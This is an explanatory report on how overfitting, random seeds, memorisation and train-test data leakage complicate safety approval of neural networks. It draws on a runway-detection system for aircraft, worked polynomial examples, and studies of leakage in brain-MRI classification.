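# Overfitting and Training Randomness as Safety Risks in Machine-Learned Models

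## What are overfitting and training randomness, and why do they matter for safety approval?

In machine learning, engineers collect examples and use an optimisation procedure to find the rules that turn inputs into outputs, rather than writing those rules themselves. This method has two weaknesses that matter for safety. A model can *overfit*, which means it fits features of its training examples that do not hold in new data, and so makes more errors in service than in training. The procedure also contains random choices, so running it twice with the same settings and examples produces two different models, and one may be worse than the other. Aircraft, road vehicles and medical devices need approval from an authority or assessor before they go into use. That approval depends on evidence about how the product will behave, and both weaknesses make such evidence harder to get.

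The running example here is a camera system that finds runways, described in *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021). The Swiss company Daedalean built it for small aircraft and studied it with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. The FAA published the report but does not treat it as policy. One neural network finds the runway in the picture and draws a box around it. A second network takes a 128-by-128-pixel crop of the picture and outputs six numbers that describe the runway's outline, plus 21 that describe how uncertain those six are. Ordinary software then works out where the aircraft is relative to the runway. In March 2021, the team flew eighteen approaches with the system in Florida. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues,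 2024), a joint report by Daedalean and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), uses a similar Daedalean product that detects other aircraft as its example.

### How a network learns from examples

A neural network is a series of simple arithmetic steps. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products and applies a fixed function to the sum, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The network that outlines the runway has roughly 2.25 million weights. They start as random numbers, so the output is meaningless at first.

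Training is the adjustment of those weights. People have already marked the runway in each picture, which takes a trained annotator about 20 seconds per frame. A program compares the network's output with the marked answer and computes an error, such as the squared difference. It then uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change to each weight would lower the error, adjusts all the weights slightly in those directions, and repeats the process with the next batch of pictures. Balduzzi and colleagues had more than 200,000 annotated real images from 14 airports and another 30,000 synthetic ones. They used about 85% of these for training, and generated around 100 million training samples from them through random crops, rotations and changes of brightness.

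Very little in this procedure is specific to runways. Much the same code would produce an aircraft detector if it were given different pictures and annotations. Cima and colleagues describe the change as a shift from functions driven by code alone to functions driven by both data and code.

### Training, validation and test sets

A network's error on the training pictures is weak evidence of how it will perform on new ones, because training adjusts the weights to lower that error. A network with millions of weights might memorize the pictures and their answers. Developers therefore divide their data into three sets. They use the *training set* to adjust the weights. The *validation set* adjusts no weights, but developers use the error on it to choose between candidate models, which can differ in network size, step size and when training stopped. They use the *test set* only after they have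 chosen, to measure the final model's error.

The runway project shows how a validation set can reveal overfitting. In the first attempt at the runway-finding network, the error on the training set fell steadily while the error on the validation set rose. The developers then simplified the network and varied the training pictures more, but the result fitted both sets badly. In the third attempt, they changed the schedule of step sizes, which brought the two errors close together but still short of the target. The fourth attempt used even more varied pictures and smaller steps, and it met the target.

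Each of those decisions used the validation set, so by the end it was no longer fresh data. A test set is therefore needed, and Cima and colleagues stress that it takes no part in the loop of training and validation. Balduzzi and colleagues add that a separate team should ideally build it from the written requirements. They used the validation data instead of a test set because their system was still in its design phase and a suitable test set would have cost too much.

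The measured error depends greatly on how much the held-back data differ from the training data. The project had several validation sets of about 2,000 images each. The table shows the errors Balduzzi and colleagues report, at one point during training, for locating the runway threshold, the end nearest the aircraft.

| Validation images | Median error (pixels) | 95th-percentile error (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
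| Random frames held back from the training flights | 1.6 | 18.3 |
| Whole approaches held back, Buochs (Switzerland) | 1.1 | 31.9 |
| Whole approaches held back, Florida | 1.8 | 12.9 |
| Whole approaches held back, Brno (Czech Republic) | 5.8 | 51.6 |
| Runways absent from the training set | 17.3 | 312.5 |

Many of the random frames differ little from the training pictures because they were taken a fraction of a second before or after one. On runways that were missing from training, the median error is about eleven times as large. The developers concluded that the network had memorised some aspects of the runways in its training set. They would have seen no sign of this if they had held back only random frames.

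### True risk and the generalisation gap

Write *f* for the function the developers want, the one that gives the correct outline for every image, and *h* for the trained model that approximates it. Let *m* measure how far apart two outlines are, and let *P* be the probability distribution of the images that the system will meet in service. The **true risk** of the model is

R(h) = E[ m(h(x), f(x)) ], with x drawn from P.

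In words, it is the expected error over everything the model has to face, each kind of image counting in proportion to how often it turns up. The training error is the plain average over the *n* training examples,

R_train(h) = (1/n) · Σ m(h(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where yᵢ is the annotation on picture xᵢ. The **generalisation gap** is the difference between them:

gap(h) = R(h) − R_train(h).

Annotations are close to the truth but not exact. One of the largest errors in the runway data occurred on a frame where the network was right and the human annotator was wrong.

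Developers can compute the training error exactly, but not the true risk, because nobody can collect every image a camera will ever take. The error on a test set is a fair estimate of the true risk only if the test images come from *P*. In *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, Kaindl and Kramer (2020) identify one of the most common assumptions in the field as being that training and test data come independently from the same distribution, which has to match the intended use.

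So someone has to define the intended use. The car industry does this with an **operational design domain** (ODD), which states the conditions under which a system is meant to work, such as places, road types, speeds and weather. *AFE 87* (Redman, Ward and Carrico, 2020), a report from a joint project of aerospace manufacturers, the FAA and NASA, suggests that aviation could easily adopt the idea. The limits for the runway system already resemble an ODD. The aircraft must be between 0.3 and 2 nautical miles from the threshold, on a glide slope between 2.5 and 8 degrees and less than 5 degrees off to the side. The sun must be more than 5 degrees above the horizon, visibility must exceed 4 kilometres, and the runway must have a hard surface and clear markings.

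Limits of this kind rule conditions in or out, but the distribution *P* must also specify how often each combination of conditions occurs. When Balduzzi and colleagues divided the range of aircraft positions into 1,000 cells, only about 700 contained any data. Most of the empty cells were situations too dangerous to fly just to take a photograph. Such rare situations also barely affect the true risk R(h), because it is an average. A model can therefore have a very low R(h) and still be badly wrong in rare conditions, which is a good reason for a safety case to ask for error figures by condition as well as overall.

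### A frozen model and a random process

Computers calculate "random" numbers from a starting number called the **random seed**. The resulting sequence looks patternless, but the same seed always produces the same sequence. In a training run, the seed determines the initial weights, the order of the pictures, and the random crops and rotations. It contains no information about runways, so nobody can tell beforehand whether seed 7 will give a better model than seed 8.

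Balduzzi and colleagues fixed and recorded their seeds so that they could repeat a run. This helps with record-keeping and in principle lets an assessor rebuild the model from its sources, although computer hardware can add small differences. It doesn't ensure that the recorded seed produces a good model.

The random choices stop when training stops. Developers then freeze the weights, which means they install the final values and nothing that happens in flight changes them. Redman and colleagues expected the first uses of machine learning in commercial aviation to involve only frozen networks. A frozen network performs fixed arithmetic, so the same image gives the same output every time, apart from slight differences caused by rounding or by the move from the training computers to the different hardware on board. Developers have to measure the network's performance again after that move.

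Redman and colleagues are more cautious. They write that claims of repeatability may not deserve trust even for a fixed model, because engineers may not fully understand its internal states. This worry seems to be more about predictability than repeatability. They also note that a slight disturbance of the input can produce an unexpected and incorrect output. This can happen even in a network that always gives the same output for the same input, because two frames that look alike to a pilot are different inputs to the network.

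It follows that the errors of a frozen model repeat as well. An image that produces a wrong outline today will produce it tomorrow, and in every other aircraft that carries the same weights. This is how a design fault in ordinary software behaves, and quite unlike the chance failure of a worn component. Chance enters in two places only. One is the world, which determines the images that the camera meets. The other is the seed. If *A* stands for the whole training recipe, *D* for the data and *s* for the seed, then the model is

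h_s = A(D, s),

and its true risk R(h_s) depends on *s*. An aircraft flies with one value of *s*, and its safety depends on how that particular run turned out.

### How approval works when people write the code

US airworthiness rules require equipment to perform its intended function under all foreseeable operating conditions. Developers usually show that software meets this requirement by following DO-178C, the industry guidance for airborne software. They break down what the system must do into high-level and then low-level requirements, and write source code that implements them. Reviewers check each step against the one before it. Testers write test cases for every requirement, covering normal and abnormal conditions, and then measure how much of the code the tests executed.

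This relies on **traceability**, which means that an assessor can start from any requirement and find the code that fulfils it and the tests that check it. Each piece of code should also trace back to a requirement, because code that doesn't may do something nobody intended.

Kaindl and Kramer point out that neither ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, nor the software part of IEC 61508, the general industrial standard, requires developers to estimate the probability of a software failure. The standards are based on the assumption that sufficiently careful development reduces the remaining risk to an acceptable level. This assumption is plausible when people have written every rule in the software and other people can read those rules.

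Two requirements from the runway project show where this tracing fails. The first is that the software must run the network on an image in under 5 milliseconds, which an engineer can trace to code and time. The second is that the network must identify runways in images whose brightness lies between 30 and 140. That ability, if the network has it, is spread over a couple of million weights and isn't written in any line of code. Redman and colleagues observe that even a complete printout of the weights and connections would not describe the intended behaviour. Tracing backward to the requirements also fails, so assessors lose their usual way of showing that nothing unintended is present. Code coverage can't fill this gap, because the program that runs the network performs much the same operations on every input. A single photograph therefore exercises nearly all of the code but gives almost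 no evidence of how the network will handle another.

Balduzzi and colleagues respond by tracing such requirements to data. The brightness requirement governs which pictures go into the training, validation and test sets, and an analysis of the network's performance, including its generalisation gap, supplements the evidence that DO-178C expects from a review of source code. EASA calls planned activities of this sort learning assurance. This approach is sensible, but it supports a different kind of claim. A reviewer who reads a rule knows what it does for inputs that no one has tried, whereas extending a measurement on some pictures to others requires a statistical argument that itself needs support.

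### Two questions for an assessor

Does the performance the developers measured hold for images outside their data? Would repeating the same training procedure produce an equally safe model?

Training randomness matters for approval partly because much of the confidence in a network comes from the soundness of the process that produced it. If that process gives varying results, it supports less confidence in any one of them. An assessor could reasonably object that two teams of programmers working from the same requirements would also write different programs, and that authorities approve the program in front of them without asking what another team might have produced. But a reviewer can read the programmers' code and judge it on its own terms, so confidence in the program depends less on how it was produced.

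There is also evidence that good average performance can hide this variation. The runway system combines four networks that differ only in their random initial weights. Balduzzi and colleagues cite earlier research that found such networks reach similar accuracy but fail on different inputs, and they say a complete assessment would have to study those differences. They use disagreement among the four networks as a sign of uncertainty. The resulting uncertainty estimate was larger than the actual errors warranted, although they would have expected such similar networks to underestimate it. They suggest that the models may be somewhat unstable.

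Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* points out that engineers may retrain a model when new operational data come in. Each time, the authority faces a product it has not seen. A reviewer can check an ordinary software update by comparing the old code with the new and concentrating on the lines that changed, but retraining from scratch changes practically every weight. Even if the average error improves, the new model may fail on a runway that the old one handled well.

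## Why does a model that memorises its training data fail on new data?

A model that reproduces every answer in its training data also reproduces the mistakes in those answers. These mistakes do little harm if each one affects only its own example, but more if they change what the model predicts for other inputs. This effect is hard to follow in a network with 2.25 million weights, but a curve through seven points is small enough to work out in full.

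### Seven points and two curves

Suppose the true relation is y = x²/2, and someone measures y at each whole number x from −3 to 3. A separate coin toss adds 1 to each measurement or subtracts 1 from it, so the noise has mean zero and variance 1. One series of tosses gives the values 5.5, 3, −0.5, 1, −0.5, 1 and 5.5.

We can fit two polynomials to these values by least squares. The first has degree 2 and three adjustable coefficients. The second has degree 6 and seven coefficients, enough to pass through all seven points. We then test both on new measurements halfway between the old ones, at x = −2.5, −1.5 and so on up to 2.5, each with its own coin toss.

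| Polynomial | Mean squared error on the training points | Expected squared error on new measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Degree 2 | 0.65 | 1.19 |
| Degree 6 | 0 | 4.83 |

No curve can get below 1 in the last column, because a coin toss can't be predicted. The quadratic comes close to 1. The degree-6 curve fits the training data perfectly but is far above 1 in that column.

At x = −2.5 the true height is 3.1. The quadratic gives 3.9 and the degree-6 curve gives 7.0, although the measurements on either side were 5.5 and 3. Each prediction is a weighted sum of the seven measurements. For the degree-6 curve at this point, the weights are 0.23, 1.35, −1.13, 0.90, −0.48, 0.15 and −0.02, which add up to 1. If the measurements had no noise, the large positive and negative terms would combine to give exactly the right height, but independent errors don't cancel like that. An error of 1 in the measurement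 at x = −2 moves this prediction by 1.35. The variance of the prediction is the noise variance times the sum of the squared weights, which is 4.23 for the degree-6 curve and 0.43 for the quadratic, so the degree-6 curve amplifies the noise that the quadratic reduces.

### Noise, bias and variance

The same bookkeeping works for any model judged by squared error. Write a new measurement as y = f(x) + ε, where f is the true function and ε is noise with mean zero and variance σ². The prediction h(x) depends on the training data *D* and the random seed *s*. Let h̄(x) be the average prediction over all the data sets of that size one might have collected and all the seeds one might have used. Then

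y − h(x) = ε + [f(x) − h̄(x)] + [h̄(x) − h(x)].

Square both sides and take the expectation. The cross terms vanish, because ε has mean zero and is independent of the training, and because h̄(x) − h(x) averages to zero by definition. What remains is

E[(y − h(x))²] = σ² + (f(x) − h̄(x))² + E[(h(x) − h̄(x))²].

The three terms are the **noise**, the **squared bias** and the **variance**. Bias is how far the recipe's average prediction lies from the truth. Variance is how far individual models scatter around that average. We can compute all three exactly for the seven points, over every possible series of coin tosses. Adding a straight line to the comparison helps.

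| Polynomial | Noise | Squared bias | Variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree 1 | 1 | 1.85 | 0.25 | 3.10 |
| Degree 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.34 | 1.34 |
| Degree 6 | 1 | 0 | 2.06 | 3.06 |

The straight line and the degree-6 curve are almost equally bad, for opposite reasons. The line cannot bend, so it misses the truth however the coins land. Averaged over many sets of tosses, the degree-6 curve matches the truth, but nearly every individual fit misses it. (For the tosses shown earlier, its error above the floor was 3.83, compared with an average of 2.06.) Textbooks generalise this into a U-shaped curve, in which added flexibility first lowers the error by reducing bias and then raises it by increasing variance.

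An assessor sees only one model and cannot tell from it alone how far it is from h̄. Finding out requires training more models on other training sets or with other seeds.

### The part that comes from the seed

A least-squares fit of degree 2 or 6 involves no seed, so all of its variance comes from the coin tosses. Once there are more coefficients than points, the seed can also add variance. Adding any multiple *c* of the product (x+3)(x+2)(x+1)x(x−1)(x−2)(x−3) to the degree-6 curve leaves the training error at zero, because the product is zero at all seven training points. At x = −2.5 the product is about 81, so even c = 0.05 moves the prediction there by 4. The data do not determine *c*. If a program finds the coefficients by taking small steps that lower the training error, as in network training, it never changes the component that has no effect on that error, so *c* keeps the value the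 random starting point gave it. Networks with more weights than training examples are in a similar position, though the algebra is much messier.

Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018), in *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*, separate the two sources with the law of total variance. If h̄_D(x) is the average over seeds for one fixed data set, then

Var(h(x)) = E_D[ Var_s(h(x) | D) ] + Var_D( h̄_D(x) ).

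The first term, the seed part, is the scatter among models trained repeatedly on the same data, averaged over data sets. A developer can estimate it for the data at hand by retraining with different seeds. The second term, the data part, is the scatter that would remain after averaging over infinitely many seeds on each data set. Estimating it requires fresh data or resampling. *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks in the Lazy and Rich Regimes* (2022) adds a separate term for the interaction between seed and data, since a seed that does well on one data set may do badly on another. The formula above counts that interaction in the seed part, which seems right for a developer who has one data set and wants to know what another run would do.

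Neal and colleagues trained 100 networks at each of several widths on standard image sets. As the networks got wider, the variance due to the training data rose slowly and levelled off. The variance due to the random seed fell once the networks were larger than they needed to be, and total variance fell with it. Bias fell too, so the error did not follow a U-shaped curve. In the widest networks, most of the variance came from the data. However, these networks had only one hidden layer, and the trend was different when they varied depth instead of width. The bias-variance decomposition is also exact only for squared error. There is no equally clean version for right-or-wrong classification, though variance remains a useful guide there.

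### Networks that fit meaningless labels

Until about 2016, the standard explanation of why some models generalise relied on **capacity**, roughly how flexibly a class of models can fit arbitrary labels. If capacity is small compared with the number of examples, then with high probability the training error is close to the true risk for every model in the class at once. Large networks generalised well despite having millions of weights, so it was natural to guess that training reaches only a small part of what the architecture can express, and that the capacity of this part, the effective capacity, is low.

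Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested that guess in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They took CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and replaced every training label with a random one, so that the labels had no relation to the pictures. They then trained ordinary networks on this data without changing any settings. The table shows the results for Inception, an image classifier with 1.6 million weights, with and without two common measures against overfitting: random cropping of the pictures, and weight decay, which penalises large weights.

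| Labels | Random crops | Weight decay | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | yes | yes | 100 | 89.05 |
| True | yes | no | 100 | 89.31 |
| True | no | yes | 100 | 86.03 |
| True | no | no | 100 | 85.75 |
| Random | no | no | 100 | 9.78 |

The network fitted the random labels perfectly and then did no better than guessing on new pictures. It could also fit pictures made of random pixels. On ImageNet, with over a million pictures in 1,000 classes, a larger network reached 95.2% training accuracy on random labels.

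With random labels, the true risk is 90% whatever the network does. If the effective capacity had been small, the training error would also have stayed near 90%, but it fell to zero, so the capacity is large enough to memorise a whole training set. The same architecture and optimiser produced a gap between training error and true risk of 90 percentage points on random labels and 14 on true ones. A measure that ignores the labels cannot explain both gaps. Zhang and colleagues make the same objection to uniform stability, the strict form of algorithmic stability, because it also ignores the labels.

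The theorems still hold. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) points out that small capacity is a condition for guaranteeing good generalisation, and that a network can generalise well without that guarantee. A later part of this report covers the guarantees that remain for such networks. In the last two rows of the table, both classifiers reached 100% training accuracy, but one was useful and the other worthless, so training error can be very weak evidence for an assessor.

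As an alternative to the capacity account, Marcu and Prügel-Bennett (2019), in *Rethinking Generalisation*, argue that training will almost certainly find a good model if bad ones, which fail on new data, are a tiny share of all the models that fit the training data perfectly. As tentative evidence, they point out that networks take longer to fit random labels, which suggests that such fits are rarer. Their argument assumes that training does not favour the bad models, and they calculated the shares only for simple cases such as the perceptron, a single artificial neuron. Even if bad models are rare among the perfect fits, a single training run could still produce one.

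### When a perfect fit does no harm

The degree-6 polynomial is an unlucky choice because it has seven coefficients for seven points, so exactly one curve fits, however wildly it has to swing. Sterkenburg and colleagues recount experiments from 2019 in which Mikhail Belkin and co-workers followed the test error past the point where models become just large enough to fit their training data exactly, which they called the interpolation threshold. As models grew, the test error fell, rose towards the threshold as textbooks predict, and then fell again, sometimes below its earlier minimum. This is called **double descent**. Beyond the threshold, many models fit the training data perfectly, and the training procedure settles on one. For linear models, gradient descent provably picks the one with the smallest weights. A larger class of models contains all the fits of the smaller class and possibly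 smoother ones, so the chosen fit can improve. Alicia Curth and colleagues dispute part of this picture. For several of the simpler methods, they find that the old U-shaped error curve returns if one measures a model's size by its effective number of parameters, though they did not examine deep networks.

A perfect fit to noisy data can be harmless, which is called benign overfitting. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (Nikolaou, 2026) shows what determines whether it is. Nikolaou made an artificial task with 4,096 training examples, about 15% of them wrongly labelled, and compared five methods that all reproduce practically every training label, including the wrong ones. Each method therefore stores the same amount of label noise, about 2,437 bits. He then measured expressed information, his term for how unpredictable a method's answer to a new input is when the training sample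 and random seed are redrawn. It is zero if every sample and seed lead to the same answer. Excess risk is the error rate above the lowest achievable.

| Method | Expressed information (bits) | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| Memorise-and-smooth | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| Random forest | 0.045 | 0.005 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.406 | 0.064 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.642 | 0.125 |
| Full-depth decision tree | 0.660 | 0.131 |

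Memorise-and-smooth, a method Nikolaou built as an illustration, looks up the stored label if the input was in the training set. Otherwise, it takes a majority vote among training examples that share the one feature that matters, so a wrong label almost never affects the answer for a new input. The nearest-neighbour rule instead copies the label of the closest training example, so every wrong label causes wrong answers for nearby inputs. Expressed information is a counterpart of variance for classification. Like variance, it is zero when all the models agree, so it doesn't detect an error they all make.

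None of the five methods is a neural network, and the evidence for networks is less reassuring. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, sort methods by what happens to the error as the training set grows without limit. It may approach the best achievable level (benign), settle somewhere above it (tempered), or become as bad as guessing (catastrophic). They flipped a share of the labels in several image data sets and trained networks to fit them perfectly. As the training sets grew, the networks showed tempered overfitting: the error on correctly labelled test images settled at a level that rose nearly one for one with the share of flipped labels. *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (2024) proves that overfitting is tempered for networks drawn at random from those that fit the data. Mallinar and colleagues used data sets of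 moderate size, and they leave open whether larger networks on other tasks do better. Until someone shows that they do on the task in question, a developer who trains a network to a perfect fit should expect annotation errors to cause errors in the product.

### Rare cases and the need to memorise

If memorised noise does harm, one might want to prevent memorisation altogether. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that this would cost accuracy. He defines how far a training procedure memorises example *i* as

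mem(i) = Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, trained with example i] − Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, trained without it],

where the probabilities run over the seed. If a network gets a picture right in 95% of runs when the picture is in the training set, and in 5% when it isn't, the value is 0.9. Averaged over examples and data sets, this number equals the expected generalisation gap.

Feldman starts from the observation that real data have a long tail. A class such as "bird" consists of many subgroups, by species, angle, background and so on, and a large share of them are rare. In a sample of *n* pictures, some subgroups appear exactly once. Suppose that nothing else in the data reveals the right label for such a picture. If its subgroup makes up about 1/n of all cases, memorising the label lets the model classify the whole subgroup correctly, which improves accuracy by about 1/n. If the picture is an outlier that will never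 recur, memorising it doesn't improve accuracy. The two kinds can't be told apart from a single picture, so the best policy is to memorise both, including some wrong labels, as long as labels are right more often than not. In his example with 50,000 samples and 50,000 possible items, whose frequencies fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, about 17% of the samples are items that appear only once. A method that fails to fit them loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy.

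Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, looked for this effect in real image sets. They trained 2,000 networks on random 70% subsets of ImageNet and compared how accurately networks trained with and without each picture classified it. About 32% of the training pictures had a memorisation value of 0.3 or more. Removing all of these lowered test accuracy by 3.4 points, while removing the same number of random pictures lowered it by 2.6. They also found 1,462 test pictures, 2.9% of the test set, on which accuracy depended noticeably on particular memorised training pictures. For 1,298 of these, it depended on a single training picture, usually one that looked strikingly similar. Memorising therefore improves accuracy on new data, though the difference between 3.4 and 2.6 points is modest.

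Feldman weights subgroups by how often they occur, and a safety case must also account for the consequences when the model gets them wrong. This gives more reason to learn the rare cases, but a network can't memorise examples that are missing from its training data. If a condition makes up 1/n of all cases and a developer draws *n* independent pictures, the chance that none of them shows it is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, or about 37%. The chance would be higher for the runway system because video frames are far from independent.

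When the training data contains only one picture of a certain kind, the network has to generalise from it to all other pictures of that kind, and a test set of similar size will probably contain too few of them to check whether it does. If the annotator mislabelled that picture, the network learns the wrong label, with no other examples to correct it. It would make sense to have a second person check the labels of the rarest pictures and, better still, to collect more of them.

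Anything that limits memorisation also reduces accuracy most on these cases. Feldman gives strong regularisation, compression of the finished model and privacy-protecting training as examples. One privacy method, which prevents a network from depending much on any single example, lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographed house numbers, where the pictures vary more. A developer who shrinks a network to fit the onboard computer therefore has one more reason to report errors separately for each condition.

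### Work since 2024

Several later works treat memorisation and generalisation as complementary. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that many realistic tasks require both, since a system must apply general rules and recall facts that follow from no rule. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends Feldman's argument to new combinations of rare features. For a runway network, that might mean a rare surface under rare lighting, when the training set contains each only separately.

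In language models, memorisation and generalisation can be hard to separate. *Reason to Rote* (2025) trained models on reasoning tasks with some wrong answers mixed in and traced which internal components were active. The components that produced correct general answers appeared to be a subset of those that reproduced the memorised wrong ones, so removing the memorised errors might also damage the reasoning. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025), models first learned facts by rote, attached to a meaningless key. After further training on 50 of the facts for each type of relation, phrased as an ordinary prompt, the models could also retrieve the other 50 from ordinary prompts.

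According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), memorising rare examples improves accuracy when few labels are wrong and may reduce it when many are. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024) describes a worse case, in which a network combines memorising with a misleading shortcut in the data. For example, if most runways in the training pictures have a road alongside, a network could use the road to find the runway and memorise the few pictures without one. The training error then reaches zero, the weights stop changing, and the network never learns what a runway looks like.

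A full explanation is still missing. The usual one is that training tends to select simple models among those that fit the data perfectly, and that simple models generalise. Classical theorems connect the capacity of a class of models to performance on new data, but Sterkenburg and colleagues find no comparable theorem for the simplicity of an individual model. Whether simple models perform well depends on the subject matter. Relying on a network's tendency towards smooth solutions therefore involves an assumption about runways as well as networks, and a safety case needs evidence for it from the intended conditions of use.

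### What the usual remedies do to variance

**More data** is the most direct remedy. If someone measures each of the seven points four times, the degree-6 curve passes through the averages, and its variance falls from 2.06 to 0.52. The straight line barely improves, because its error is mostly bias. The errors in the new data must be independent, though, and those in extra frames from the same approach largely aren't.

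**Data augmentation** adds altered copies of the existing examples. In the polynomial case, suppose the developer knows that the true curve is symmetric and adds a mirror image of every measurement. The fit then averages the errors from the two sides, and the variance of the degree-6 curve drops from 2.06 to 1.54. If the true curve were not symmetric, the copies would be wrong and would add bias. For Inception, random crops raised test accuracy by about three and a half points without weight decay, the largest improvement in the table above. The crops and brightness changes in the runway project likewise make the network less dependent on the framing and light of a particular picture, but they cannot supply images of airports that nobody photographed.

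**Weight decay** adds a penalty on the size of the weights, which tends to flatten the predictions. A crude version would multiply every prediction of the degree-6 curve by 0.9. That multiplies the variance by 0.81, introduces a little bias, and lowers the error above the noise floor from 2.06 to 1.71. Real weight decay shrinks the weights most where the data constrain them least, so it can also remove seed variance. In the example with the undetermined multiple *c*, the penalty selects the same value of *c* regardless of the starting point. Mallinar and colleagues prove that a fixed penalty of this kind makes kernel regression, a simpler relative of neural networks, benign under mild conditions. The effect on actual networks is often small. Inception gained 0.3 points from weight decay without random crops and lost 0.3 with them.

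**Early stopping** ends training before the network has fitted the noise, which works because networks tend to learn the broad pattern first. Mallinar and colleagues trained a network on a constant function with noisy values. It came close to the best achievable error early on, and its test error began to rise at about the time its training error fell below the noise level. Their early-stopped image classifiers were nearly benign even with many flipped labels. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) shows the effect on variance in diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise. Two models trained on entirely separate data learned the same function until they began to memorise, then diverged. The number of training steps before memorisation grew in proportion to the size of the training set. With too little data, the models began to memorise before they had learned the deepest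 rules of the task, so no stopping time would have helped. Early stopping may also prevent a network from learning rare examples, which it tends to fit late.

A developer can also average the outputs of several networks trained with different seeds. Averaging *k* networks reduces the variance caused by the seed to 1/*k* of its value, so averaging the four networks in the runway system would leave a quarter of it. The variance caused by the data does not change, because all four networks learned from the same pictures and the same annotation mistakes.

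## How can a model pass its tests and still be overfitted?

A badly overfitted model can score well on held-back data if the test examples are not independent of everything that shaped the model, or do not come from the same distribution as the data it will be used on. In either case, the test error does not reliably show whether remedies for overfitting have worked. Test data lose their independence when closely related examples end up in the training set, or when developers keep adjusting the model to raise its test score. They come from the wrong distribution when developers collect them under conditions that differ from those in which the model will be used.

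### Leakage between training and test data

**Data leakage** means that information about the test examples reaches the model during training. A common cause is randomly splitting data that come in groups. A video contains hundreds of nearly identical frames, and a brain scan consists of many slices of one head. If a developer shuffles the frames or slices before dividing them into training and test sets, almost every test picture has a neighbour in the training set. The network can then pass the test by recognising the video or the patient and repeating the label it memorised.

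Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, measured how much this matters. They trained networks to tell patients with Alzheimer's or Parkinson's disease from healthy people, once with all slices mixed before the split and once with each person's slices kept on one side of it. Half the people in each data set were healthy, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The table shows test accuracy for one of their three networks.

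| Data | People kept apart (%) | Slices mixed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's, 200 people | 66.1 | 97.0 |
| Alzheimer's, 34 people | 54.3 | 99.3 |
| Parkinson's, 200 people | 46.9 | 94.4 |
| Parkinson's, 34 people | 43.0 | 97.8 |
| Random diagnoses, 200 people | 49.3 | 94.8 |

For the last row, the researchers gave each person a random diagnosis, so there was nothing to learn, but the network still scored about 95%. It could do this by memorisation because the test included people from the training data. Zhang and colleagues also trained on random labels, but they tested on new pictures, which exposed the problem. The networks here overfitted heavily even when no person appeared in both the training and test data, so better training might have narrowed the gap.

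The inflation can also be small. Researchers often report it as a rise in the **area under the curve** (AUC), the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen sick patient higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (2026) found that mixing patients raised the AUC of two leukaemia detectors by only 0.039. Both detectors used fixed image features that training could not adapt to individual patients. The researchers expect larger gaps for networks trained end to end, but did not test this.

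Dividing each video by time doesn't solve the problem. *The frame-level leakage trap* (2026) compares three ways to split the data for a network that processes video scenes. The network scored 17.65 decibels (higher is better) when frames were split randomly, 17.28 when it trained on the earlier part of each scene and was tested on the later part, and 16.16 on entirely new scenes. Holding back the last seconds of each runway approach for testing would fail in the same way, because the airport, weather and camera stay the same.

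Some kinds of leakage are easier to find afterwards than others. *Near-duplicate contamination inflates brain MRI benchmark performance* points out that a program can find identical or nearly identical pictures by comparing them, but needs identity records to find different pictures of the same patient. Public data sets often lack such records. One Alzheimer's collection had none, so *A hybrid CNN–BiLSTM network with additive attention for automated four-stage classification* compared the pictures themselves. It found a nearly identical picture in the training set for 91% of its 960 test slices, and it treats its own results as an upper bound.

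Widely used benchmarks have the same fault. According to *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026), the test set depends on the training set in 41 of the 128 data sets in the UCR archive, a standard collection of time series. In one of them, 37% of the test series are exact copies of training series. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) reports that every benchmark it examined had some test images that also appear in the large, general image collections used for pretraining, a first round of training.

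One engineer interviewed for *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (2026) had pooled the images from all vehicles and split them at random, 70% for training and 30% for validation. Another participant described unexpectedly high performance in scenarios with little data as a warning sign of leakage. The design and verification groups said they had never come across a specific example of leakage in their daily work. They may have been careful, or they may have missed it because leakage produces good scores, which few people investigate.

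### Whether practice has improved

*Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* (Young, Gates and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 44 studies. The 27 that confirmed they had kept each person's data from appearing in both the training and test sets reported accuracies between 66% and 90%, while those at high risk of leakage reported 95% to 99%. The studies also differ in data and methods, so leakage may not explain the whole difference, though the experiment by Yagis and colleagues shows that it could.

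The share of high-risk studies fell from 66.7% in 2016–2019 to 9.5% in 2022–2023, but this is weak evidence of progress because the first period contains only three studies, two of them high-risk. Only 15.9% of the 44 studies tested their model on data from elsewhere.

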